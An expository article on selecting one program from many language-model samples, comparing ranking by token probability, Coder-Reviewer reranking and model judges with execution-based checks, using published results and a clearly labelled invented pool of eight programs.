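# Choosing Among AI-Written Programs: Model Probability versus Running the Code

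## Choosing one program from many samples

A language model will usually write a different program each time it gets the same coding task, and only some of those programs work. A user can ask for ten or a hundred programs, but a coding assistant normally has to return one, so something has to choose among them. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the general procedure, in which the model produces a set of outputs in parallel and a selection mechanism reduces the set to one final answer. Each sampled program is a *candidate*, and the candidates for one task form a *pool*.

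Unlike most other text, a program can be run, so there are two kinds of evidence for choosing among samples. One is the model's confidence, meaning either the probability it gave the program while writing it or its verdict on reading the program back. The other is what happens when the program runs. The probability takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes it anyway. Running the code requires inputs, usually some idea of the right outputs, and a sealed-off environment in case the program does damage. If running the candidates rules out all the incorrect ones, the model's confidence is redundant. If a mixture of correct and incorrect programs remains, confidence might still help to separate them, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

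### How one prompt gives many programs

A model writes a program as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the next step takes it into account. The probability of a whole program is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

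$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a program gets longer, so researchers usually add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. This gives the program's *sum log-probability*, a negative number that is closer to zero for more likely programs.

*Temperature* sets how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Writing z(v) for the score of a token v and T for the temperature, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, give a formula for the probability p(v) that v comes next, in which the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary:

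$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z(v)/T}}{\sum_{w} e^{z(w)/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens could come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At temperature 0, the model always takes the top token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives the same program every time. Above 0, the model can pick a different token near the start, such as `sorted` instead of `max`, which changes the scores of everything after it. The resulting programs may differ only in a variable's name. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that they may also differ in the whole algorithm.

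Variation among samples is useful because a model that usually fails at a task may sometimes succeed. If each sample is correct with probability q, independently of the others, then k samples contain at least one correct program with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. The paper shows three of the problems, which Codex solves in a single sample with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The second is to sum the odd elements in even positions of a list. A single sample will probably get it wrong, but ten samples contain a correct program about 84% of the time. For the third problem, a hundred samples contain a correct program only about 39% of the time.

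The same paper prints eight random samples for each of eight random problems, which give a fair idea of what a pool looks like. For a function that tests whether a number is prime, Codex wrote three correct programs and five wrong ones. Three of the wrong ones are identical loops that return True for 1. For a function that splits a string at commas and spaces, Codex wrote one correct program and seven wrong ones, four of which split only at spaces.

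More samples do not always help. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out that when q is exactly zero for a task, no number of samples from the same model will produce a correct program, so the share of tasks with a correct candidate can level off below 100%. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software repositories. Doubling the pool from eight candidates to sixteen raised the share only from 79.0% to 79.2%. This plateau could mean that q is zero on the remaining tasks or just very small.

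Samples also resemble each other, so a pool of 50 amounts to a good deal fewer than 50 separate attempts. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, drew 50 programs per problem from each of 24 models, on 1,000 contest problems, and estimated how many distinct algorithms each set contained. Human solutions scored 14.27, where 1 means that all the solutions are alike. The most varied model scored 4.84, although the model pools were about twice as large as the human ones. Programs that share an algorithm may well share its mistakes too, though Jangra and Muresan did not measure that.

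Raising the temperature adds some variety but can reduce the number of correct programs. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best when they drew one sample, and 0.8 when they drew a hundred and needed only one to be correct. *S\** (2025) also reports that results improve at moderate temperatures, up to about 0.7, then level off or decline. In Jangra and Muresan's tests, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 point to the diversity score, and raising it to 1.2 added only another half point, while the weaker models wrote fewer correct programs. Asking a model for a solution unlike those it had already produced increased diversity much more, bringing one model's score to 8.83.

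Users of several current models cannot set the temperature. In June, Willison (2026) noted in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* that this Anthropic model no longer supports the setting, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if it includes a temperature setting. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows much the same for OpenAI's reasoning models. Users of these models can still send the same request many times, but to get extra variety they have to change the request. He et al. tried 18 ways of doing so without changing the task, including swapping in synonyms, reversing the sentence order and adding a remark about the weather.

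### Supplied, model-written and hidden tests

A test for a program consists of an input and, usually, the output a correct program would give. For choosing a program, the important facts about a test are where it comes from and who may see it beforehand.

*Supplied tests* come with the task, and the procedure for choosing a program may use them. Problems in APPS, a benchmark of contest-style tasks, include three input and output examples in the description. The description of the prime-number function contains seven, one of which shows that 1 is not prime, and all five of Codex's wrong programs fail at least one of the seven. Everyday work may not come with any tests, and according to He and colleagues, tests rarely exist before someone has implemented the function.

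If tests are missing, a model can read the task and write some. These *model-written tests* may include expected outputs, which the model can get wrong, or only inputs. Running the candidates on inputs alone can show that two of them disagree or that one crashes, but not that a particular output is wrong.

Researchers run *hidden tests* only after choosing a program, to decide whether it counts as correct. Programming contests judge their entrants in the same way, and HumanEval has an average of 7.7 such tests per problem. In published results, "correct" therefore means that the program passed the hidden tests, though it may still fail on other inputs.

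### An invented pool of eight programs

This example illustrates the arithmetic with a pool of eight invented programs, whose token counts, log-probabilities and outputs are also invented. The task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. The only supplied test expects 2 for the input `[3, 1, 2]`.

| Program | How it works | Tokens | Sum log-probability | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[5, 5, 4]` | `[-1, -2]` | `[7]` |
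|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Removes duplicates, then sorts | 24 | −12.0 | 2 | 4 | −2 | None |
| B | Careful loop over the list | 60 | −24.0 | 2 | 4 | −2 | None |
| C | Sorts the list and takes the second value from the end, with no length check | 10 | −4.0 | 2 | 5 | −2 | error |
| D | As C, with a length check | 20 | −7.0 | 2 | 5 | −2 | None |
| E | Behaves as D, written differently | 30 | −13.5 | 2 | 5 | −2 | None |
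| F | Returns the maximum | 6 | −2.7 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| G | Long and repetitive, crashes | 120 | −24.0 | error | error | error | error |
| H | Loop that starts both values at 0 | 55 | −27.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The right answers for the last three inputs are 4, −2 and None, and only A and B give all three. C, D and E all sort the list without removing duplicates, so a repeated maximum also takes second place. C also fails on a one-element list, where there is no second value. H tracks the largest and second-largest values seen so far but starts both at 0, so a list of negative numbers never changes them.

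B's log-probability of −24.0 means that the model had about one chance in 26 billion of writing exactly that text. Any particular long text is improbable, just as any particular sequence of 35 coin tosses is, and there are many ways to write a careful loop, so the low probability is not a sign of a bad program.

### Measuring how well a choice works

*Selected accuracy* is the share of tasks for which the chosen program is correct. *Oracle accuracy* is the share for which the pool contains at least one correct program. It is named for an imaginary chooser who already knows the hidden-test results, and no real selection rule can exceed it on the same pools. Chen and colleagues printed 64 Codex programs for eight problems. Eleven of the programs are correct, and they cover five of the problems. Oracle accuracy on this small set is therefore 62.5%, whereas picking a program at random would succeed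 about 17% of the time.

A related figure, *pass@k*, describes the model instead of one particular pool. It is the chance that k fresh samples include a correct program, averaged over tasks, so pass@1 is the accuracy of taking a single sample and doing no choosing at all. Drawing k samples once per task and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n for each task (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones and calculated

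$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct program. In the invented pool, n is 8 and c is 2. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. For k = 2, 15 of the 28 pairs contain neither of the correct programs, A and B, so the estimate is 1 − 15/28, or about 0.46. For k = 4, it is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

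Chen and colleagues proved that taking c/n as the success rate and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. For k = 4 this shortcut gives 0.68, while the counting formula gives 0.79. Suppose a model is right half the time and we draw two samples, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The samples contain zero, one or two correct programs with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.625. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the true 0.75. The shortcut is too low because it in effect puts each sample back before drawing the next, so it can draw the same failed program twice.

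When samples are independent, pass@k equals the expected oracle accuracy of a pool of k. The two can differ when the samples depend on one another. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), whose decoding methods produce dependent samples, reports the share of pools with a correct answer as a ceiling for any selector and states that it is not pass@k. Majority voting was below this ceiling in all the paper's comparisons, which covered mathematics, science and code, by a median of 4.2 percentage points.

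The distance between selected and oracle accuracy is all that a better way of choosing could gain. It can be wide: 33 points in the 2021 Codex experiment, when the model's own probability did the choosing. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure how much of the available improvement a method captures:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{selected accuracy}-\text{pass@}1}{\text{oracle accuracy}-\text{pass@}1}$$

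In their software experiment, a single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, the pools of eight contained a correct fix for 79.0%, and their method of choosing solved 76.4%. The method therefore recovered 9.4 of the 12 available percentage points, or 78.3%. A share of zero would mean that choosing did no better than a single attempt, and a negative share would mean that it did worse. The calculation leaves out the other 21% of the tasks because no method can choose a correct fix from a pool that has none.

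## Ranking programs by the model's own probability

The cheapest way to choose a candidate uses numbers that the model has already computed. While the model writes a program, the software running it can record the log-probability of each token. It then combines these values into one score per program and returns the program with the highest score, without running any of them. The two standard scores for a program of n tokens are

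$$\text{sum}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{\text{sum}}{n}$$

The text with the highest sum is the one the model was most likely to write. The mean describes a typical token. For example, a mean of −0.5 corresponds to a token probability of about 0.61. Many papers instead report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of minus the mean, so the program with the lowest perplexity also has the highest mean.

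Both scores pick an incorrect program from the invented pool. F has the highest sum, −2.7, but it only returns the maximum. Dividing by the number of tokens moves G from a tie for sixth place to first, with a mean of −24.0/120, or −0.2, but G crashes on every input. D is next at −0.35, followed by B and C at −0.4, E and F at −0.45, and A and H at −0.5. The only correct programs are B, which ties for third place by the mean, and A, which ties for last.

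### The Codex experiment of 2021

Chen and colleagues considered a coding assistant that has no tests and should show its user a single completion. They tried ranking programs by mean token log-probability on Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions known to be correct. With 100 samples per HumanEval problem at temperature 0.8, the program with the highest mean was correct on 44.5% of the problems, and the pool contained a correct program for 77.5%. They report 37.7% accuracy for a single sample. On these figures, choosing by the mean gained 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points available, or about 17%.

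That share may be too low, because the paper's figures for a single sample do not quite agree. A separate comparison in the paper lists Codex-S's accuracy as 32.2% at temperature 0.8, which would raise the share to 27%. The paper also reports that ranking by the mean beat random ranking by 11.6 points, averaged over pools of 1 to 100 samples, which fits the 32.2% figure better.

Choosing by the sum did worse, and Chen and colleagues found that for the original Codex it could be slightly less accurate than picking at random.

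### Length and degenerate programs

Adding a token can never raise the sum of a program's token log-probabilities. Code that checks for an empty list or removes duplicates needs extra tokens, and each of them can lower the sum.

Averaging removes this penalty but lets predictable padding raise a program's score. Suppose a program has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, for a sum of −10. Now add 80 tokens of repetitive code at −0.02 each, since the model can predict the repetition almost perfectly once the pattern has started. The sum falls to −11.6, but the mean rises from −0.5 to about −0.12. The program now ranks above most sensible ones, even though the padding does nothing for the task.

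In *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) saw both effects in samples from a later Codex model. Ranking by the sum favoured short programs, many with only a `return` or `pass` statement, while ranking by the mean favoured long, often repetitive ones. On MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python problems, both rankings became less accurate as the pool grew towards 50 programs.

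Extra candidates can hurt because the rule always takes the most extreme score, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad program with an extreme score. If 2% of samples are degenerate and always rank first, a pool of five contains at least one about 10% of the time, and a pool of 50 about 64% of the time.

To test the biases, Zhang and colleagues planted three useless programs among the samples for each MBPP problem. One contained only a return statement, one printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines, and one contained only a comment repeating the task description. They measured each planted program's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The nearly empty program ranked high under the sum, and the repetitive one ranked high under the mean. The program with the copied description ranked high mainly under the reviewer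 score, which depends on how well the task description can be predicted from the program.

Simple rules catch the most obvious cases before ranking. Zhang and colleagues discarded programs that were empty or contained only `return` or `pass`. They also discarded any program that the zlib compression tool shrank to less than a quarter of its size, since repetitive text compresses well. They stripped out comments and the text of printed messages so that a program could not score well by restating the task. The table gives the later Codex model's percentage accuracy with and without these rules.

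| Choice | HumanEval, with rules | HumanEval, without | MBPP, with rules | MBPP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.2 | 48.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Highest sum | 45.1 | 38.1 | 59.8 | 55.3 |
| Highest mean | 60.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

Without the rules, the sum loses about 7 points on HumanEval, which leaves it 10 points below a random choice. The mean loses only half a point on each benchmark. Its advantage over a random choice ranges from 11 points on HumanEval to less than 2 on MBPP. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, the sum does better, reaching 74.1% compared with 69.9% for the mean and 65.2% for a random choice. Before ranking the programs, Zhang and colleagues removed those that crashed, so these results also depend partly on execution.

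Rules like these don't remove programs with ordinary mistakes. Without F and G in the invented pool, C would rank first by sum and D would rank first by mean. Both programs look reasonable but give the wrong answer when the maximum appears twice.

### What the probability of a text measures

A high probability means that the model was likely to write a program, but the program may still be poor. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) demonstrates this for speed. For each task, the experimenters drew 64 samples, ran them to remove the incorrect ones and looked for fast code among the rest. Choosing the most probable correct program succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the least probable. The paper's explanation is that training data contains far more naive code than expert-optimised code. The result does not show that unusual code is more often correct, since the experiment compared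 only correct programs.

The probability that a model writes an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is right, even if the model judges its own answers perfectly. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) considers a question where a model is more than 50% confident in one answer. If that confidence is 70%, the model will be right most often if it always gives that answer. It then writes the answer with 100% probability, although the answer still has a 70% chance of being right.

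Programs add a further problem because the same program can be written in many ways. Suppose a model writes one particular wrong program 30% of the time and a correct program the other 70%, spread evenly over 1,000 versions with different variable names and layouts. Each correct version has a probability of 0.07%, so the most probable text is wrong even though the model is usually right. Output voting can add up the correct versions' probabilities by grouping programs that return the same results, but this requires running them.

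A mistake can also be too small to show up in a program's mean log-probability. Suppose a 200-token program contains one wrong token with a probability of 0.1, where the right token would have had 0.9. The difference in log-probability is about 2.2, which changes the mean by only 0.011. Replacing a variable name with a synonym could easily change the mean by more.

### Token confidence and correctness in newer models

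These are reasons to expect a weak signal, and recent measurements mostly show one. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They averaged each program's token probabilities and compared the programs that passed the tests with those that failed. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, CodeLlama's correct programs averaged 0.962 and its wrong ones 0.956. The other three models had gaps of 0.008 to 0.012. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks make heavy use of software libraries, wrong programs averaged higher than correct ones for two models, including CodeLlama (0.956 versus 0.943).

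They also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program is scored as less certain than a randomly chosen correct one. This figure, the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Perplexity, which ranks programs in the same order as the mean log-probability, had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.67 on HumanEval+ and between 0.52 and 0.62 on MBPP+, the version of MBPP with more tests. None of the 17 measures that Rathnasuriya and Yang computed from generated programs reached an AUC of 0.70 for any model on either benchmark.

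These figures compare programs for different tasks, so they could overstate how well confidence works for choosing among candidates for the same task. A model may be more certain on easy tasks. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the best predictor, with an AUC of 0.70, was the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the model's probabilities for the next token before it had written any code. Every candidate for a task would get the same value, so it can't help choose between them.

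Choosing only a model's most probable programs helped for some models and failed badly for others. Among the top 10% of CodeLlama's programs on MBPP+, 65.8% were correct, compared with 46.0% overall. For OpenCoder, the top 10% were no better than the rest. On BigCodeBench, where CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks, Rathnasuriya and Yang found no correct programs in its most probable quarter.

A score can rank programs poorly and still be well *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the programs with a score of 0.8 are correct. Raw token probabilities are poorly calibrated too, averaging 0.92 for a model that is right less than half the time. Rathnasuriya and Yang corrected them by fitting a curve from confidence to observed correctness, which they checked on programs left out of the fitting. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability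 and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). For CodeLlama on MBPP+, the correction reduced the error from 0.459 to 0.248. But predicting the overall pass rate of 46% for every program would give 0.46 × 0.54, which is also 0.248. The correction therefore fixed the general overconfidence but added almost no information about individual programs. A curve that always rises with confidence also can't help with selection, because the same program still ranks first.

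Training a model to follow instructions can raise the probabilities it assigns to its programs without making those probabilities more useful for telling correct programs from wrong ones. After such training, the average token probability of OpenCoder's wrong programs on MBPP+ rose from 0.869 to 0.922, while the AUC went from 0.523 to 0.509, a change well within statistical noise. For DeepSeek-Coder the AUC rose from 0.439 to 0.565, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

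A more direct test ranks candidates for the same task. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, drew eight programs for each of 150 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. They scored each chosen program by the share of hidden tests it passed, which gives partial credit to wrong programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder, taking the first sample scored 0.481 and taking the one with the highest mean scored 0.463. For Codestral, the scores were 0.380 and 0.376. These differences are small, so I would read them as no benefit rather than evidence of harm. Choosing by the share of available tests passed scored 0.676 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.601 for Codestral.

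On 25 security-related coding tasks, Ramesh and Huang found that choosing the program with the highest mean log-probability did worse than taking the first sample for three of four models. They attribute this to fluent, plausible code that fails its tests, and say that length bias was not the cause. Their results are hard to reconcile with the gain Codex-S showed in 2021, but the models, tasks, pool sizes and scoring all differ, and no experiment has isolated the effect of each difference.

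Confidence may also be a poor guide to when a model should try again. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activity. When the estimate was high, the model rewrote its program, up to five attempts. Accuracy fell in five of six settings, by 3 to 10 points. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the HumanEval part used only 31 problems, so one problem changes the score by about 3 points.

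### Confidence over a reasoning trace

Many newer models write a reasoning trace, a passage of working that can be thousands of tokens long, before they give the program. A score averaged over the whole response then mostly reflects the trace. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four such scores, each the average of a value calculated at every token. The table shows these values at one position, using the three-token vocabulary from the temperature example, at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. Here p(v) is the probability of token v, V is the size of the vocabulary, and the model writes the most probable token.

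| Score | Value at one token | Probabilities 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | Probabilities 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log p of the token written | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Negative entropy | Σ p(v) log p(v) | −0.83 | −0.44 |
| Probability gap | top p minus second p | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ log(V·p(v)) | 0.31 | 1.04 |

All four rise when the model concentrates its probability on one token. Only the first depends on which token the model writes. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from being equal, and is 0 when they are all equal.

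Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed the last of these, self-certainty, for choosing among samples. They found that the mean log-probability gave high scores to long responses and to responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Self-certainty largely avoided this problem, which looks much like the bias towards repetitive programs. On a mathematics benchmark, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 17.7% for the first usable answer to 22.0% with 32 samples.

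The gains were smaller when the task was to predict the output of a Python program. The first answer was right 42.9% of the time, and choosing by self-certainty raised this to 45.4% with eight samples and 45.8% with 64. A majority vote over the predicted outputs reached 47.6% with eight samples and 50.4% with 64. For writing programs, Kang and colleagues report that self-certainty beat greedy decoding on LiveCodeBench with both models they tried, and improved with more samples. They did not ask for a reasoning trace on those tasks, and they did not compare self-certainty with the mean log-probability, so the result does not show which score is better for code.

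Averaging over a long response creates a different length problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that entropy per token tends to increase as a model generates more text, and that this improves only slowly with model size. That would put long traces at a disadvantage, whereas Kang and colleagues found that the log-probability favoured them. The direction of the length effect probably depends on the model and the kind of text.

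These averages may also be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) drew ten reasoned answers per question from three small models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They then recalculated the confidence scores while preventing the model from using earlier steps when it scored later ones. If the scores depended on whether each step followed from the last, choosing by them should have become much less accurate. Average accuracy fell only from 51.8% to 50.0% for Qwen, from 32.0% to 29.7% for Llama and from 32.4% to 32.1% for Phi. Shuffling the steps often made little difference either. There were exceptions, such as a drop from 52.0% to 45.5% for Qwen on hard science questions, so I think the scores mostly, but not only, reflect fluency. The study did not test code, but nothing about the scores is specific to mathematics.

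Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its responses, can strengthen or weaken the signal depending on the reward. Jin and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They rewarded one copy for passing tests and the others for high confidence on one of the four scores. After about 100 steps, all four scores separated correct from incorrect programs better in the model trained on tests than in the model trained on self-certainty. The self-certainty model had become more confident in both kinds of program, and the gap between them had shrunk as a result.

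The confidence rewards also shortened average responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on tests still averaged about 5,300. The self-certainty model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench eventually fell to 9.3%, compared with 15.4% for the test-trained model at step 100. Short, repetitive responses can easily get a high confidence score, much as G's padding did in the invented pool. The experiment compares two kinds of reward, so it does not show whether ordinary training on tests makes a model's confidence more informative than it was before.

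### Access to the probabilities

All of these rankings require token probabilities. Self-certainty and entropy require the probability of every possible token at each position. Anyone who runs an open model can record these probabilities, which is one reason Rathnasuriya and Yang chose open models. A customer of a hosted service can use only the probabilities the provider returns.

One way around this is to have an open model score text that another model wrote. Kim and Kim, for a different purpose, used a model with half a billion parameters to score larger models' answers. Average accuracy was 5.1 points lower for Qwen, 3.7 for Llama and 1.6 for Phi than when each model scored its own answers. The substitute can therefore keep part of the signal, at least on reasoning questions. Because researchers need access to a model's probabilities, they tend to test open models. The largest that Ramesh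 and Huang used for code had 33 billion parameters, and Rathnasuriya and Yang's had 8 billion, so these results are weak evidence about the confidence of the strongest models now in use.

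## Judging programs without running them

Ranking by probability uses values the model already computed while writing the programs. A model can also read each finished program and judge how well it fits the task, which takes some extra computation. Researchers have trained classifiers to predict test results from a program's text, and have chosen programs by how closely their text resembles the rest of the pool. None of these methods requires running the programs, though some of the experiments below first removed programs that crashed.

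### When nobody can run the candidates

These methods matter most when running the candidates is impossible or unsafe. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a coding assistant that makes suggestions inside an unfinished project. A suggested function may need files or libraries that the machine lacks, and the code around it may not work yet. The function could also delete files if it ran outside a sealed-off environment.

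Other programs run but produce outputs that are hard to compare. Two correct plotting programs may use different colours, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would count them as different. A new test for a database query needs a new database, and Zhang and colleagues call creating one a challenging problem on its own. Environments for running shell commands are also hard to obtain, so the shell-command benchmark NL2Bash scores each generated command by its textual similarity to a reference answer.

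A lack of tests is a weaker reason to avoid running the programs. If they can run and they return simple values, output voting needs only inputs, which a model can write.

### Coder-Reviewer reranking

Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring probability in both directions: how likely the program is given the description, and how likely the description is given the program. For a Python function, the steps are:

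1. The model writes a pool of programs from a prompt containing the function's header and then its description.
2. For each program, the software builds a new prompt in the opposite order: the header, the program, and then a comment asking for a description of the function above.
3. The same model reads the original description as the continuation of this prompt, and the software adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model writes nothing new.
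4. The software adds this reviewer score to the program's own log-probability and returns the program with the highest total.

Before step 2, Zhang and colleagues give every function the same name, since a name like `get_decimal` would make the description easy to predict regardless of what the code did. If the prompt includes worked examples, they reverse the order in those too.

Writing x for the description, y for the program, and |x| and |y| for their lengths in tokens, the two versions of the score are

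$$\text{sum}=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x\mid y),\qquad \text{normalised}=\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{|y|}+\frac{\log p(x\mid y)}{|x|}$$

Dividing by |x| puts the reviewer score on the same scale as the program's mean log-probability. It does not change how the reviewer score ranks the candidates for a task, because they all share one description.

The table applies both formulas to five programs from the invented pool. The reviewer scores are also invented, for a description of 20 tokens.

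| Program | Program given description | Description given program | Sum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (removes duplicates, then sorts) | −12.0 | −14 | −26.0 | −1.20 |
| B (careful loop) | −24.0 | −15 | −39.0 | −1.15 |
| C (sorts, keeps duplicates) | −4.0 | −20 | −24.0 | −1.40 |
| F (returns the maximum) | −2.7 | −32 | −34.7 | −2.05 |
| G (long, repetitive, crashes) | −24.0 | −50 | −74.0 | −2.70 |

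F had the highest summed log-probability and G the highest mean, but both now fall behind because the phrase "second-largest distinct value" is not easy to predict from either program. The sum picks C, which is so short that its own log-probability outweighs a mediocre reviewer score. The normalised version picks B, which is correct.

### The link to mutual information

Zhang and colleagues show that the sum is a case of an older formula from research on dialogue systems, where models tended to give bland replies that suited any question. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. For a description and a program, it is the logarithm of p(x, y) divided by p(x)p(y). The older formula puts a weight α, between 0 and 1, on the program's overall probability. Since p(x, y) equals p(y | x)p(x),

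$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)^{\alpha}}=\log p(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p(y)$$

Here p(y) is the probability of the program when the model has not seen the description. Bayes' rule gives it in terms of the other quantities:

$$\log p(y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)-\log p(x\mid y)$$

Substituting this into the right-hand side above gives

$$(1-\alpha)\log p(y\mid x)+\alpha\log p(x\mid y)-\alpha\log p(x)$$

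The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. With α set to 0.5, the other two terms are half the Coder-Reviewer sum. Ranking by that sum therefore gives the same order as ranking by log p(y | x) − ½ log p(y).

Subtracting half of log p(y), a program's log-probability without the description, penalizes generic programs. A function body that contains only `return` is likely under almost any header, so its p(y) is high. Suppose a generic program has a log-probability of −3 with the description and −4 without it, while a specific program has −8 and −20. The generic one scores −3 + 2 = −1 and the specific one scores −8 + 10 = 2, so the specific program ranks higher even though the model was about 150 times less likely to write it from the description.

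The derivation assumes that all these probabilities come from one consistent distribution over descriptions and programs, but the probabilities a language model assigns under two different prompts need not be consistent. Zhang and colleagues tested the other side of the equation by deleting the description from the prompt and measuring p(y) directly. This version was correct on 55.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 56.7% for the Coder-Reviewer sum. With length normalisation, which the derivation does not cover, the scores were 50.7% and 62.5% respectively.

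### Results of the 2022 study

The study covered eight models from three families and six datasets: HumanEval, two versions of MBPP, Spider database queries, NL2Bash, and 155 questions about plotting. For the main results, Zhang and colleagues sampled 125 programs per problem at temperature 0.4 and averaged over random pools of 25. For each of the 48 model-dataset pairs, they compared the better of the two combined scores with the better of the sum and mean log-probability. The combined score did better in 43 pairs, by up to 17 percentage points. All five exceptions involved CodeGen models. Eight of the pairs use NL2Bash, so their results measure similarity to a reference command, not correctness.

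The next table gives percentage accuracy for Codex002, the later Codex model in the previous section. For the first column of results, Zhang and colleagues ran each program on one example, removed those with runtime errors, and chose from the rest. For the other columns, they chose without running any programs. The MBPP column uses the cleaned-up version of that benchmark.

| Choice | HumanEval, crashes removed | HumanEval | MBPP | Plotting |
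|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.2 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 |
| Highest sum | 45.1 | 38.7 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Highest mean | 60.2 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Reviewer score alone | 61.2 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Coder-Reviewer, sum | 56.7 | 50.6 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Coder-Reviewer, normalised | 62.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 64.9 |

On HumanEval, most of the improvement over a random choice comes from the mean log-probability. The normalised combination adds 2.3 points to it once programs that crash are removed, but only 1.3 points if no programs are run. The reviewer score alone beats the mean only when crashing programs are removed first, so some of its apparent strength depends on execution. The combination's benefit is much larger on the plotting questions, at 7.8 points, where outputs are awkward to compare.

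The normalised version of the formula does better on HumanEval and plotting, while the plain sum does better on MBPP, so a user with no labelled tasks to try them on would have to guess which to use. Changing the weight α from 0.5 usually gained less than a point. Zhang and colleagues found that Coder-Reviewer reranking often beat output voting, though they noted that voting does worse when its test inputs are poor.

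### Asking a model for a verdict

A simpler approach is to show a model the task and a program and ask whether the program is correct. The model can answer yes or no, give a score, or compare two programs and pick the better one. It can also reason before it answers, and this approach works with hosted models that don't return token probabilities.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on pairs of programs for contest problems. One program in each pair had passed all the tests and the other had failed at least one. The judge first wrote its own solution to compare with the two programs, and saw every pair in both orders. Guessing would score 50%. On 2,103 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 82.0% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 79.2%. Models that did not write a long reasoning trace did little better than guessing, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.3%.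 Reasoning mattered more than size or special training. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, reached 71.2%, while a 70-billion-parameter model trained as a judge reached 57.4%.

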